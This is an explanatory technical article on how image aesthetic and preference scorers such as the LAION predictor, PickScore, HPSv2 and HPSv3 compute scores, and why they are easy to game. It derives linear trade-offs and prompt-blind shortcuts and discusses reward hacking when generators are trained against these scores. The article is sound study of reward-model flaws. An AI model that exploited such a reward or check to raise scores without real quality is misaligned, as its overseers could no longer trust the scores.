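# Why learned image aesthetic and preference scorers are easy to game

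## What image scorers are and what they are used for

An image scorer is a machine-learning model that takes a picture, sometimes with a text description of what it should show, and returns a single number meant to predict how much people will like the picture. Developers of image generators use these scores when asking people would be too slow or expensive. A high score does not always mean a good picture. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) ran four common scorers on two generated portraits. One, by Stable Diffusion v1.5 (2022), had misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and over-smoothed skin. The other, by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 (2026), had no obvious flaws. All four scorers rated the older, flawed portrait higher, most likely because its face was more attractive.

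The authors themselves judged the newer portrait to be the better picture, and one pair of faces proves little. The result still needs explaining, because all four scorers learned from large collections of human comparisons between images.

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, which start with random noise and remove it over a number of steps, guided by the prompt at each step. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different picture, and some of these pictures are much better than others. Developers therefore want a way to separate good pictures from bad ones across thousands of results. The standard measure before learned scorers, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set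 of real photographs. It does not rate individual pictures or take the prompt into account.

### CLIP and embeddings

Most image scorers are built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents it. A good model gives two photographs of the same dog similar embeddings, even if they differ in every pixel.

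CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, whose embeddings have the same length, so that a picture and a sentence become directly comparable. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and g(t) the embedding of text t, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

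OpenAI trained the networks on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to a given image. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from the others, and it requires no labelling by hand. Captions name objects and places but also styles and techniques ("oil painting", "black-and-white portrait"), so the embeddings carry information about both what a picture shows and how it looks.

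This lets people build on CLIP for other tasks with little computation. Training the best CLIP model took two weeks on 256 GPUs, but that only has to be done once. Anyone can then run images through the finished network and fit a very small model to the embeddings. OpenAI tried this with linear classifiers, which only compute weighted sums of the embedding's numbers. On 20 of 26 datasets, CLIP's features gave better results than those of the best public model from ImageNet, the large hand-labelled image collection that the field had relied on until then.

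A scorer of this type has a large pretrained network, called the backbone, that produces the embedding, and a small head that turns the embedding into a score. A developer can keep the backbone frozen (unchanged) and train only the head, or can fine-tune the backbone by continuing its training on human ratings. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Adapting a CLIP model to create PickScore, one of the most widely used scorers, took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

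Reusing CLIP saves training, but the scorer also takes on CLIP's weaknesses. Without further training, CLIP did only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image and at estimating how far away the nearest car was. A head on a frozen backbone can use only the information in the embedding, so the score may have similar gaps.

### Aesthetic scorers and preference scorers

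An aesthetic scorer scores an image without using the prompt, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a fire engine. The best-known aesthetic scorer is the LAION predictor, from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model on CLIP embeddings, trained on ratings from 1 to 10 of how much people liked an image.

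A preference scorer takes an image and its prompt as input. It is trained, mainly on human choices between images that share a prompt, to score the chosen image higher than the rejected one. *Human Preference Score* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP this way and defined its score, HPS, as 100 times the cosine similarity between the prompt and image embeddings. ImageReward (2023) uses BLIP, another model trained on images and captions. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) trained PickScore on the choices of people who generated images in a public web app. A few weeks later, *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 choices by paid annotators.

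The newest preference scorers are no longer built on CLIP. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) argued in *HPSv3* that CLIP and BLIP features are too limited to capture what people respond to, so they used a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input. *HPSv3++* (2026) uses the same design with a newer vision-language model.

| Scorer | Year | Input | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
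| LAION predictor | 2022 | image | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen |
| HPS | 2023 | image and prompt | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned |
| ImageReward | 2023 | image and prompt | BLIP |
| PickScore | 2023 | image and prompt | CLIP-H, fine-tuned |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | image and prompt | CLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned |
| MPS | 2024 | image and prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | image and prompt | Qwen2-VL |
| HPSv3++ | 2026 | image and prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B |

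The two kinds of scorer are not interchangeable. Kirstain and colleagues tested several of them on 500 pairs of images held out of PickScore's training, measuring how often each scorer picked the image the user had preferred. PickScore was right 70.5% of the time and unadapted CLIP 60.8%. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as chance (which is above 50% because the metric gives credit for ties). It may still separate a good photograph from a blurred product shot, but its score did not help predict which of two images from the same prompt the user preferred.

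Human judges scored only 68.0% on the same test. They were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt, so their score reflects the difficulty of the task more than any superhuman ability in PickScore.

### Four uses

Scorers serve to filter training data, to evaluate generators, to pick the best of several outputs, and to act as the reward in training.

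The LAION predictor is best known for its use in filtering training data. Schuhmann applied it to the 2.37 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to images across the web, and published subsets by minimum score. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000, or about one in 3,800, at least 6.5. The team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or more, so a linear formula had removed roughly three quarters of the candidates before training began. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image and use that subset to fine-tune generators and test new training methods. It is hard to establish how much today's commercial generators depend on such filtering,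 because developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data.

Scorers also filter training data for other scorers. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used real photographs to represent the upper end of image quality. They sorted internet photographs into categories and kept the 10% in each that an aesthetic predictor scored highest, a total of 57,759 images. Any bias in that predictor therefore entered HPSv3's training examples of high-quality images.

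To evaluate an image generator, a developer generates images from a fixed list of prompts and reports their average score. The evidence for using a preference scorer this way is fairly strong. When Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generators on 100 ordinary photo captions, PickScore's results had a correlation of 0.917 with those of human judges, while FID's had a correlation of −0.900, close to the reverse of the human order. Wu and colleagues built a public benchmark on HPSv2, with separate prompt lists for animation, concept art, painting and photography. Developers also use aesthetic scorers for evaluation, although these cannot measure whether an image matches its prompt.

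Best-of-n selection means generating n images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues varied both the starting noise and the wording, adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt, and used different scorers to select the best image. Human raters preferred the image selected with PickScore to the generator's plain output in 71.4% of comparisons, so selection with a decent scorer helps. They preferred it to the image selected with the LAION predictor in 85.1%. This larger margin is indirect evidence that selecting with the LAION predictor may have been worse than not selecting at all.

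A scorer's output can also serve as the reward that a generator is trained to increase. The generator produces images, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most extensive application of reward models, its term for scorers. The paper also describes a lighter method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of a single image, step by step, to raise the score.

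Training on human preferences is now the norm among openly available image generators. In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of all 18 models on the open-weight leaderboard of LMArena, a site where visitors vote between images. Ten had been trained on preferences, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Some methods train directly on human choices without a scorer, so at most ten of the 13 models with clear documentation used one.

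The oldest scorer in the table, the LAION predictor, is still in use. NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit, NeMo Curator, includes it as the standard tool for judging image quality, and the toolkit's documentation page, *Aesthetic Classifier*, recommends it for filtering and ranking images. Taylor and colleagues found that LAION had released no successor as of January 2026. Recent studies of scorer bias, including those by Mannering and colleagues and by Abdel Magid and colleagues, still test it.

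### Gaming a scorer

Gaming a scorer means raising its score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. When a training process does this, researchers call it reward hacking. Gaming requires only an imperfect score and a procedure that searches for high values of it, so it can happen without anyone intending it.

An image's score is s = q + e, where q is how much people would like the image and e is the scorer's error. When two generators are compared by their average scores over a thousand ordinary images each, random errors in either direction largely cancel, and an error that raises both averages equally doesn't affect the comparison. A fairly poor scorer can therefore rank generators quite well, which helps explain why PickScore agrees so closely with people about whole generators even though it wrongly predicts nearly a third of their individual choices.

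An average score is trustworthy because the errors cancel, but they do not cancel when scores are used to select images. Suppose someone generates many images and keeps only the one with the highest s. A high s can come from a high q or a high e, and this procedure does not distinguish between them. The chosen image will usually be better than average, but its error will usually be larger than average too, because selection tends to discard images with negative errors.

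Averaging scores over many images does not remove an error that favours one generator over another. If a scorer overrates smooth skin, a generator that smooths every face will have an inflated average, however many portraits are scored.

Training a generator on the score is the most demanding use, because it changes which images the generator produces. If the scorer slightly overrates strong colour, each update that strengthens the colours raises the reward, and the score doesn't indicate when to stop. After enough updates, the generator may produce images unlike any that people rated when the scorer was built. *HPSv3++* identifies this drift as a cause of reward hacking, because the generator keeps changing while the scorer stays fixed. In one training run, the spread of HPSv3's scores across generated images shrank from 1.07 to 0.82. Part of that decline may reflect the images becoming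 more alike, which is a common result of training against a fixed score. Abdel Magid and colleagues list further failures from earlier work, including high-scoring images that don't match the prompt and generators that produce the same image from different starting noise.

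## How the LAION predictor turns an image into a number

The LAION predictor is the simplest scorer in wide use. CLIP processes the image, and the predictor then computes just a weighted sum of CLIP's output, so some of its errors can be derived with a little algebra.

### Origin

The idea dates from December 2021, when Katherine Crowson, a programmer of AI art tools who posted as RiversHaveWings (2021), computed CLIP embeddings for the photographs in AVA, a collection with ratings from 1 to 10. She fitted an ordinary linear regression to predict each photograph's mean rating from its embedding. This gave her a direction in CLIP's embedding space that she could use to make generated pictures look better. Someone replied recommending a non-linear method, but Crowson doubted her software could handle it with roughly 220,000 examples.

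The first version, LAION's *aesthetic-predictor*, had the same design, a single linear layer from 768 numbers to one. LAION trained it on only 4,000 or 5,000 rated images (LAION has given both figures). Schuhmann (2022) published the code for the second version, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, that June, and people now usually mean this version when they refer to the LAION predictor. He had far more ratings for it, and he tried heads of different depths, with and without non-linear steps. Some of the non-linear heads had slightly lower error, but Schuhmann still chose a linear one because he found its ranking of LAION-5B images the most visually appealing. In a video that Taylor and colleagues found, he explained that it "worked best just from visual inspection".

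Crowson released similar models at about the same time. In *simulacra-aesthetic-models*, published under the name crowsonkb, she calls them "remarkably simple" and suggests using them to remove obviously poor images from training data, which is much easier than finding the best picture among many good ones.

### The computation

Several software libraries contain copies of the predictor, including pyiqa, an open-source collection of image-quality measures. Take a picture 1536 pixels wide and 1024 high:

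1. The code shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels, the default that Bumblebee, another machine-learning library, lists for CLIP. The picture is now 336 × 224.
2. It keeps the central 224 × 224 square and discards the rest, in this case a third of the width.
3. It shifts and rescales the red, green and blue values by fixed constants, the same for every image.
4. The frozen CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, divides the square into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. It processes them together with one extra element, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. A final projection of the class token gives the embedding f(x), a list of 768 numbers.
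5. The code divides the embedding by its own length, z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1.
6. The head turns z into the score.

Only the head learned from ratings. Its training minimized the mean squared error

L = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the score of training image i, yᵢ the mean of the ratings people gave it, and N the number of images. Under this loss, an error of two points costs four times as much as an error of one. If the embedding doesn't reveal whether people will love a picture or hate it, the cheapest prediction is somewhere in the middle.

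Scores therefore bunch together, which helps explain why so few images in LAION-5B reached 6. Scores fall between 1 and 10 because the ratings did, not because the code limits them to that range.

### Five layers that amount to one

Descriptions of the head differ. *Text to Image Generation and Editing*, a 2025 survey, describes it as five multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers on top of CLIP. An MLP is the standard small neural network and can normally represent curves, thresholds and interactions between its inputs. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic*, however, calls the predictor a linear classifier.

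The predictor's code contains five layers, which turn the 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. An ordinary MLP has an activation function between each layer and the next, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In pyiqa's copy, all four ReLU lines are commented out, so they don't run. The only other steps between the layers are dropout, which zeroes random values during training and does nothing during scoring.

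Without activation functions, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Two such layers in a row give

W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)z + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again one matrix and one constant. Applying this repeatedly reduces all five layers to

s = w · z + b

where w is a single list of 768 weights and b a single number. The head stores 927,969 parameters, but 769 would produce exactly the same scores. The extra layers and the dropout can affect which weights training arrives at. They cannot give the finished head any ability that a single layer lacks.

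### What a linear score implies

Because z has length 1, the score can also be written as

s = b + ‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the image's embedding and w. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so no image can score above b + ‖w‖ or below b − ‖w‖. The maximum belongs to one point on the sphere, the one where z points the same way as w. Real images may never reach it, since they occupy only part of the sphere.

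If the embeddings lay on a globe with w pointing to the north pole, the score would depend only on latitude, so two places on the same parallel would tie however far apart they were. On the predictor's sphere, an embedding can begin to move in 766 independent directions without changing its score. A foggy harbour and a studio portrait can tie, which is unavoidable when one number stands for a whole picture. A good picture and a bad one can also tie if their embeddings differ only in directions perpendicular to w, which is a more serious problem.

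The weighted sum also lets a gain in one feature offset a loss in another. Suppose that moving an embedding a small distance in one direction makes the picture more colourful and adds 0.2 to the score, and moving it in another damages the subject and subtracts 0.1. Making both changes raises the score by about 0.1. The head cannot treat a damaged subject as disqualifying, or give credit for colour only when the subject is intact.

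*From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) presents a scorer that makes this kind of addition visible by giving each named feature a weight and adding up the results, with a small correction for anything those features don't capture. For one test photograph, the features that stood out were vivid colour, colour harmony and the rule of thirds (placing the subject a third of the way across the frame). The version with the correction slightly outperformed a plain linear regression on the same CLIP features. Simple addition can evidently predict ratings of ordinary photographs quite well, which probably helps explain the LAION predictor's popularity.

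If embeddings could move freely, moving along w would raise the score fastest for every image. Embeddings must have unit length, however, which changes the steepest direction a little. It differs from w by |90° − θ|, where θ is the angle between the embedding and w. For an embedding 75° from w, the difference is 15°, so the steepest directions for two such embeddings are at most 30° apart. A portrait and a landscape can therefore gain points by moving in nearly the same direction.

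LAION's image search used the same idea. According to LAION's documentation, the tool could add a fixed "aesthetic embedding" to any query's embedding and then rescale the sum.

This holds for embeddings but not for pixels. CLIP's encoder is strongly non-linear, so the pixel changes that move a portrait's embedding along w may have little effect on a landscape's score. For the same reason, stronger colour may not always raise the score, even with a linear head. At some point the encoder may represent the picture as garish, which may lower the score.

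In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues trained an image generator to raise the LAION predictor's score, using 45 animal names as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator produced very similar high-scoring images. We would expect this from a score with a single best direction and no access to the prompt, but it doesn't prove that these properties caused the similarity, because generators can also lose variety when trained on more complicated scores.

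### A worked example

Suppose an embedding of length 1 had only three numbers, representing how intact the subject is, how strong the colour is and how polished the finish is. Let the weights be w = (1, 2, 2) and the constant b = 5. The length of w is 3, so scores run from 2 to 8. A regression might produce these weights if nearly all its training photographs showed intact subjects, so that ratings depended more on colour and finish.

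Suppose an image generator makes two pictures of a violinist, one plain and one glossy. In the plain one, the hands and instrument are right, but the colours are muted and the finish is ordinary. The glossy one has rich colours and smooth light, but the fingers merge with the strings. Most people would presumably prefer the plain one.

| Picture | Subject | Colour | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
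| Plain violinist | 6/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 | 7.29 |
| Glossy violinist | 2/7 | 6/7 | 3/7 | 7.86 |
| Highest possible score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 8.00 |

The glossy picture loses 0.57 points on its subject but gains 0.86 on colour and 0.29 on polish, so it scores 0.57 higher overall. The highest-scoring combination consists mostly of colour and polish. A picture with a perfectly sound subject but no colour or polish, (1, 0, 0), scores only 6.

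Different weights would cause the same problem with other pictures. With w = (2, 2, 1), the plain violinist scores higher than the glossy one, 7.86 to 7.71. But if the plain picture had slightly duller colour and a slightly better finish, (6/7, 2/7, 3/7), the two would tie, and with any less colour it could lose. As long as colour has a positive weight, more of it can make up for some damage to the subject.

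Normalization limits how far a single feature can raise the score. With the original weights, tripling the plain picture's colour before rescaling the embedding to length 1 raises the score from 7.29 to 7.55. If colour keeps growing until it is much larger than the other two features, the score falls back towards 7. A search for the highest score will therefore settle on the mixture in the table's last row rather than on colour alone.

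A non-linear head could represent a rule such as "no score above 5 if the hands are wrong". To learn it, the head would need training images in which wrong hands lowered the rating, and a backbone whose embedding distinguishes wrong hands from right ones. In CLIP's real embedding, features such as colour and subject correspond at best to approximate directions, which may overlap, rather than to single numbers.

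### What the frozen backbone leaves out

If two pictures have the same embedding, any head gives them the same score, no matter how good its training data is. If their embeddings differ slightly, a linear head's scores for them can differ by at most the norm of its weight vector, ‖w‖, times the distance between the embeddings.

Some information disappears before CLIP's network processes the picture. The 1536 × 1024 original has about 1.57 million pixels, but the encoder receives only 50,176, about 3% as many. An iris 30 pixels wide shrinks to 6 or 7 pixels, less than half the width of one patch. A misshapen iris may be obvious at full size and almost invisible at this scale. Fine skin texture, film grain and slight blur also become harder to detect.

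Cropping removes both ends of the image's longer side and changes the composition of what remains. In a 16:9 image, the central square covers only 56% of the width, so a subject a third of the way across the original appears a fifth of the way across the crop. The predictor therefore cannot properly judge a composition based on the rule of thirds.

Some older evidence suggests that an image's aspect ratio matters. Wang (2019), in *Aspect Ratio Preserving Multi Patch Image Aesthetics Score Prediction*, used several patches from each image while preserving its aspect ratio, and reduced squared error on AVA by 18% compared with a simple neural network. The improvement was also significant for images with unusual aspect ratios. The method also differed in other ways, so preserving the aspect ratio may not account for all of the gain.

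More information is lost inside the network, because CLIP learned only to match pictures with captions. If "a woman playing the violin" is enough to pick out the right picture from thousands of others, training does not reward the network for encoding how many fingers she has. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP recognizes objects well but struggles with actions, spatial relations and the states of objects. It attributes this to matching whole captions, which tends to miss the details in them, and to the rarity of the combinations needed to learn fine distinctions.

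*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) points out that CLIP's training compares only the class token's output with the caption, not the final outputs for the individual patches, and that these patch outputs represent local content poorly. The LAION predictor doesn't use the patch outputs either, so a local flaw can affect its score only if the network has carried some trace of it into the class token.

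The embedding loses visual detail to varying degrees. It may retain a little information about a malformed hand, and further training can make it retain more. *un²CLIP* (2025) trained CLIP's image encoder with a generator that turns embeddings back into pictures, so that the embeddings would keep more visual detail while staying compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

Even so, CLIP's features are unusually good at predicting aesthetic ratings. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) compared frozen image encoders on ratings of art, fashion and landscapes. The best encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, reached an average rank correlation of 0.706 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It clearly outperformed networks trained on ImageNet's object labels, which *XPASS-Vis* attributes to CLIP's training on captions.

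*Projecting Beauty* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that DINO encoders, which learn from images without captions or labels, also support accurate aesthetic predictions, so captions can't be the whole explanation. A good general numerical description of an image seems to contain much of what people respond to, even if nobody designed it to.

### Head or backbone?

Changing one part at a time can separate the two limits. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) did this with CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller relative of the LAION predictor's backbone. It compared a linear readout of the frozen embedding, a non-linear readout of the same embedding, and a version with a fine-tuned backbone. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings from two datasets. AVA's ratings measure how much people liked a photograph, while KonIQ-10k's measure technical quality, including distortions.

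| Dataset | Frozen, linear | Frozen, non-linear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.790 | 0.830 | 0.890 |

On AVA, replacing the linear readout barely helped, which fits Schuhmann's experience that non-linear heads had only slightly lower error. Fine-tuning did not help at all. On KonIQ-10k, fine-tuning helped a lot, so the frozen embedding must have left out evidence of technical quality that the network could extract once fine-tuned.

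The correlation in the AVA row measures performance on ordinary photographs, where sound subjects, pleasant colour and a good finish often go together, so it doesn't show that the linear head is harmless. A picture with fused fingers and superb lighting hardly ever occurs among those photographs, but an image generator can produce many such pictures. A scorer could get every one of them wrong and still have a correlation of 0.71 on AVA.

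The same gap between ordinary photographs and everything else may explain why Schuhmann preferred the linear head despite its higher error. A more flexible head can fit its training images more closely but give erratic scores to the logos, screenshots and product shots found on the wider web. This is a guess, as he gave no reason beyond how the results looked.

### Later versions

In May 2024 a developer outside LAION, using the name discus0434, released the best-known successor, *Aesthetic Predictor V2.5*. It replaces CLIP with SigLIP and is meant to handle a wider range of images. SigLIP is a Google model that also learns from images and captions, but it is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. The new backbone changes what information reaches the head, but its training on captions means it may still have some of CLIP's blind spots. Any linear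 head placed on it would allow the same trade-offs as before.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable, although both use a scale from 1 to 10. The developer's documentation, *SigLIP-based Aesthetic Score Predictor*, treats 5.5 or more as a great score, while researchers usually use a threshold of 6.5 for the LAION predictor. Switching versions without changing the threshold will select a very different set of images.

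Other developers have tried to address particular limits of the LAION predictor. Jannchie, in *SILVA*, keeps the backbone frozen but uses a SigLIP 2 model with an input of 384 × 384 pixels, almost three times as many as CLIP ViT-L/14 receives. Jannchie trains the head on one person's ratings and does not claim that it represents anyone else's taste. somepago, in *AestheticSigLIP*, fine-tunes the backbone, preserves the picture's proportions and uses several of the network's layers, including early ones that carry more information about colour and sharpness. *ERNIE-Image-Aes* replaces the CLIP-style encoder and its small head with a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. It reports predicting ratings substantially better than the LAION predictor across photography, anime, design and everyday snapshots.

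## How preference scorers use the prompt and why it counts for little

The LAION predictor never receives the prompt. Preference scorers do, but several of them only weakly penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong thing, and the newest of the widely used ones often favors such a picture. This is partly because of how they learn from human choices.

### How image and prompt become one score

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's two separate networks. The score is the dot product of the image embedding f(x) and the prompt embedding g(t), times a constant:

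s(x, t) = T f(x) · g(t)

Both embeddings have length 1, so the dot product is the cosine similarity. T is a scale factor that CLIP learned in its original training. HPSv2 reports its scores with T set to 100. In CLIP before fine-tuning, the scaled similarity measures how well a caption fits an image. Fine-tuning on human choices changes what it measures but not the formula.

The scorer combines the image and the prompt only in this last step. The image network produces the same embedding whatever the prompt asks for, so mentioning a chair in the prompt doesn't make the network encode the chair's position in more detail.

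*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the prompt and image earlier. It builds on BLIP, whose text network uses cross-attention to draw on the image while processing the prompt, so the representation of each word can include information from different parts of the picture. A small MLP then turns the combined result into a score. Overfitting was a problem during training, and keeping 70% of BLIP's transformer layers fixed gave the best accuracy.

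HPSv3 passes the image and the prompt together through a single vision-language model, Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, and an MLP again produces the score. Ma and colleagues trained all the parameters. They used images of 448 × 448 pixels with the original proportions preserved, which give HPSv3 much more visual detail than the CLIP-based scorers receive. Its backbone can also parse fairly complicated sentences. If architecture alone explained weak handling of the prompt, HPSv3 should handle the prompt best of the four scorers.

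### Learning from choices

All four scorers learn from comparisons between images that share a prompt. To connect scores with choices, they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of images x₁ and x₂ for prompt t, the probability that a person prefers x₁ is

P(x₁ ≻ x₂ | t) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

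Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the network to reduce

L = −log P(chosen ≻ rejected | t)

which is small when the chosen image has a clear lead and large when the rejected one does. Kirstain and colleagues also let users declare a tie, in which case PickScore's training aims for a probability of 50%. *Human Preference Score* applied the same idea to groups of up to four images.

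HPSv3 adds an estimate of uncertainty. Its MLP produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each image's score, and the predicted probability is averaged over the scores that μ and σ describe. Large spreads pull the prediction towards 50%, which limits the damage from pairs that annotators labelled inconsistently. The change raised accuracy on PickScore's test set from 70.6% to 72.8%, but added less than a percentage point on the other three sets that Ma and colleagues tried.

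The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If a scorer added five points to every image for one prompt and subtracted three for another, its predicted probabilities would stay the same. Training therefore doesn't directly determine whether a 9 for a portrait is better than an 8 for a street map. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers train these models on pairs and then use them to score single images. This mismatch is harmless when two generators receive the same prompts, because any offsets cancel. It matters more when someone applies one minimum score to images with different prompts.

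### The prompt-free part of the score

The formula for PickScore and HPSv2 also shows how a scorer can learn to predict choices while making little use of the prompt. The argument below is derived from the formula, not from an experiment.

Take a large collection of prompts and let ḡ be the average of their embeddings. Each prompt's embedding is this average plus whatever is particular to that prompt:

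g(t) = ḡ + δ(t)

Substituting this into the score gives

s(x, t) = T f(x) · ḡ + T f(x) · δ(t)

The first term, a(x), depends only on the image. Like the LAION predictor, it gives the numbers in the image embedding the same weights for every prompt. The second term, m(x, t), depends on how well the image matches the prompt, and for any one image it averages to zero over the prompts in the collection.

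When two images share a prompt, the difference between their scores is

s₁ − s₂ = [a(x₁) − a(x₂)] + [m(x₁, t) − m(x₂, t)]

Both images were generated from the same prompt. If the prompt was "a fox in the snow", both probably show a fox in the snow, so their matching terms will often be close. They may still differ a lot in colour, sharpness and finish. If raters usually choose the better-looking image, the prompt-free difference alone predicts most of their choices.

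Once the prompt-free term predicts most choices, training has less effect on the matching term. Each correction is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the scorer currently gives to the choice the person made. P starts near 50%, so each pair contributes a correction of about 0.5. After the prompt-free term has raised P to 95% for a pair, the correction is 0.05, a tenth as much. The scorer then learns about matching mainly from pairs in which people chose the plainer image and pairs in which both images look equally good.

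In CLIP's original training, a term that depends only on the image was the same for all the captions CLIP had to choose between, so it cancelled and could not help. In preference training, terms that depend only on the prompt cancel instead, and the prompt-free image score keeps its full effect.

Suppose the prompt is "a blue chair to the left of a lamp". A generator makes a dull picture with the right arrangement and a glossy one with the chair on the wrong side. A scorer might rate them as follows (the numbers are invented).

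| Picture | Prompt-free term a | Matching term m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull, chair on the left | 20.0 | 0.9 | 20.9 |
| Glossy, chair on the right | 21.2 | 0.5 | 21.7 |

The matching term is correctly higher for the dull picture, but the glossy one still leads by 0.8 points overall, which corresponds to a 69% chance of being preferred. A user who cares about the arrangement therefore gets the wrong picture.

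One can split ImageReward and HPSv3 scores in a similar way, even though they are not dot products, by defining a(x) as an image's average score over many prompts and m(x, t) as the rest. Any score can be split this way, so the split doesn't show how large each part is. If raters often rejected attractive pictures that missed the request, the same training would produce a strong matching term. The prompt-free term also isn't purely aesthetic. In unadapted CLIP, it measures how much an image resembles an average caption.

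*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the score as a function of the image, with the text embedding as only a parameter. It attributes bias mainly to the image branch, because when a generator trains against a scorer, the corrections pass back through the image network and not the text network. Its training method, SRPO, scores the same image with different words added to the prompt and subtracts one score from the other, which would cancel ḡ.

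### Signs of the shortcut in training

An experiment with HPSv2 somewhat supports the derivation. Wu and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of trainable layers and measured how often each agreed with human choices on their test set. The standard version reached 83.27%. Accuracy was 82.89% with the text network's layers fixed, so fine-tuning that network added less than half a percentage point. Accuracy fell to 78.37% with the image network's layers fixed.

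This last figure is still far above the 65.1% of unadapted CLIP, even though the image embeddings stayed almost the same. Training the text network may have shifted all the prompt embeddings in a common direction, which would change ḡ and turn the prompt-free term into a better aesthetic score. The LAION predictor, whose image embeddings are also frozen, reached 76.8% on the same test. The two figures are close, which fits this explanation, though the text network may also have learned something about individual prompts.

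To try to keep more of CLIP's ability to match images to prompts, Kirstain and colleagues trained a version of PickScore to rank the chosen image above both the rejected one and all the images from other prompts in the same batch. A scorer that ignored the prompt would do badly at this. They expected accuracy to drop only slightly, but it fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. Perhaps the images from other prompts were so easy to rule out that training on them did little to improve the model's choices between two images for the same prompt.

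*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that a scorer can learn to predict human choices without losing its ability to check a picture against a sentence. It trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's comparisons. The resulting scorer agreed with human choices 66.3% of the time, but its accuracy on a set of visual-understanding tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, including an 18-point drop on What's Up, a test of spatial relations. An extended training method, CrossPairs, recovered nearly all of the lost understanding and kept preference accuracy at 66.3%.

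Some developers now use additional rewards to address this problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry scorer on about 5 million Arena leaderboard votes covering more than 100 generators. It says that such a score "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence", and it adds separate rewards for showing what the prompt requests and for leaving out unwanted additions.

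### How well image-only scores predict choices

The LAION predictor never sees the prompt, so it should do badly at predicting which of two images people prefer if their choices depend mostly on the prompt. In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested several scores on 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts. The LAION predictor agreed with the human choice 57.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for CLIP's matching score, 57.8% for BLIP's matching score and 65.1% for ImageReward.

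Those baselines are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the LAION predictor and CLIP was small, and with a larger CLIP model it almost disappears on the same test set (first row below). The table gives accuracies that Ma and colleagues collected for four test sets. The last column gives the accuracy of the scorer trained on the matching dataset. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to train HPSv2 and HPSv3.

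| Test set | CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION predictor | Scorer trained on matching data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 57.1% | 57.4% | 65.1% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 70.5% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 83.3% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | 76.9% |

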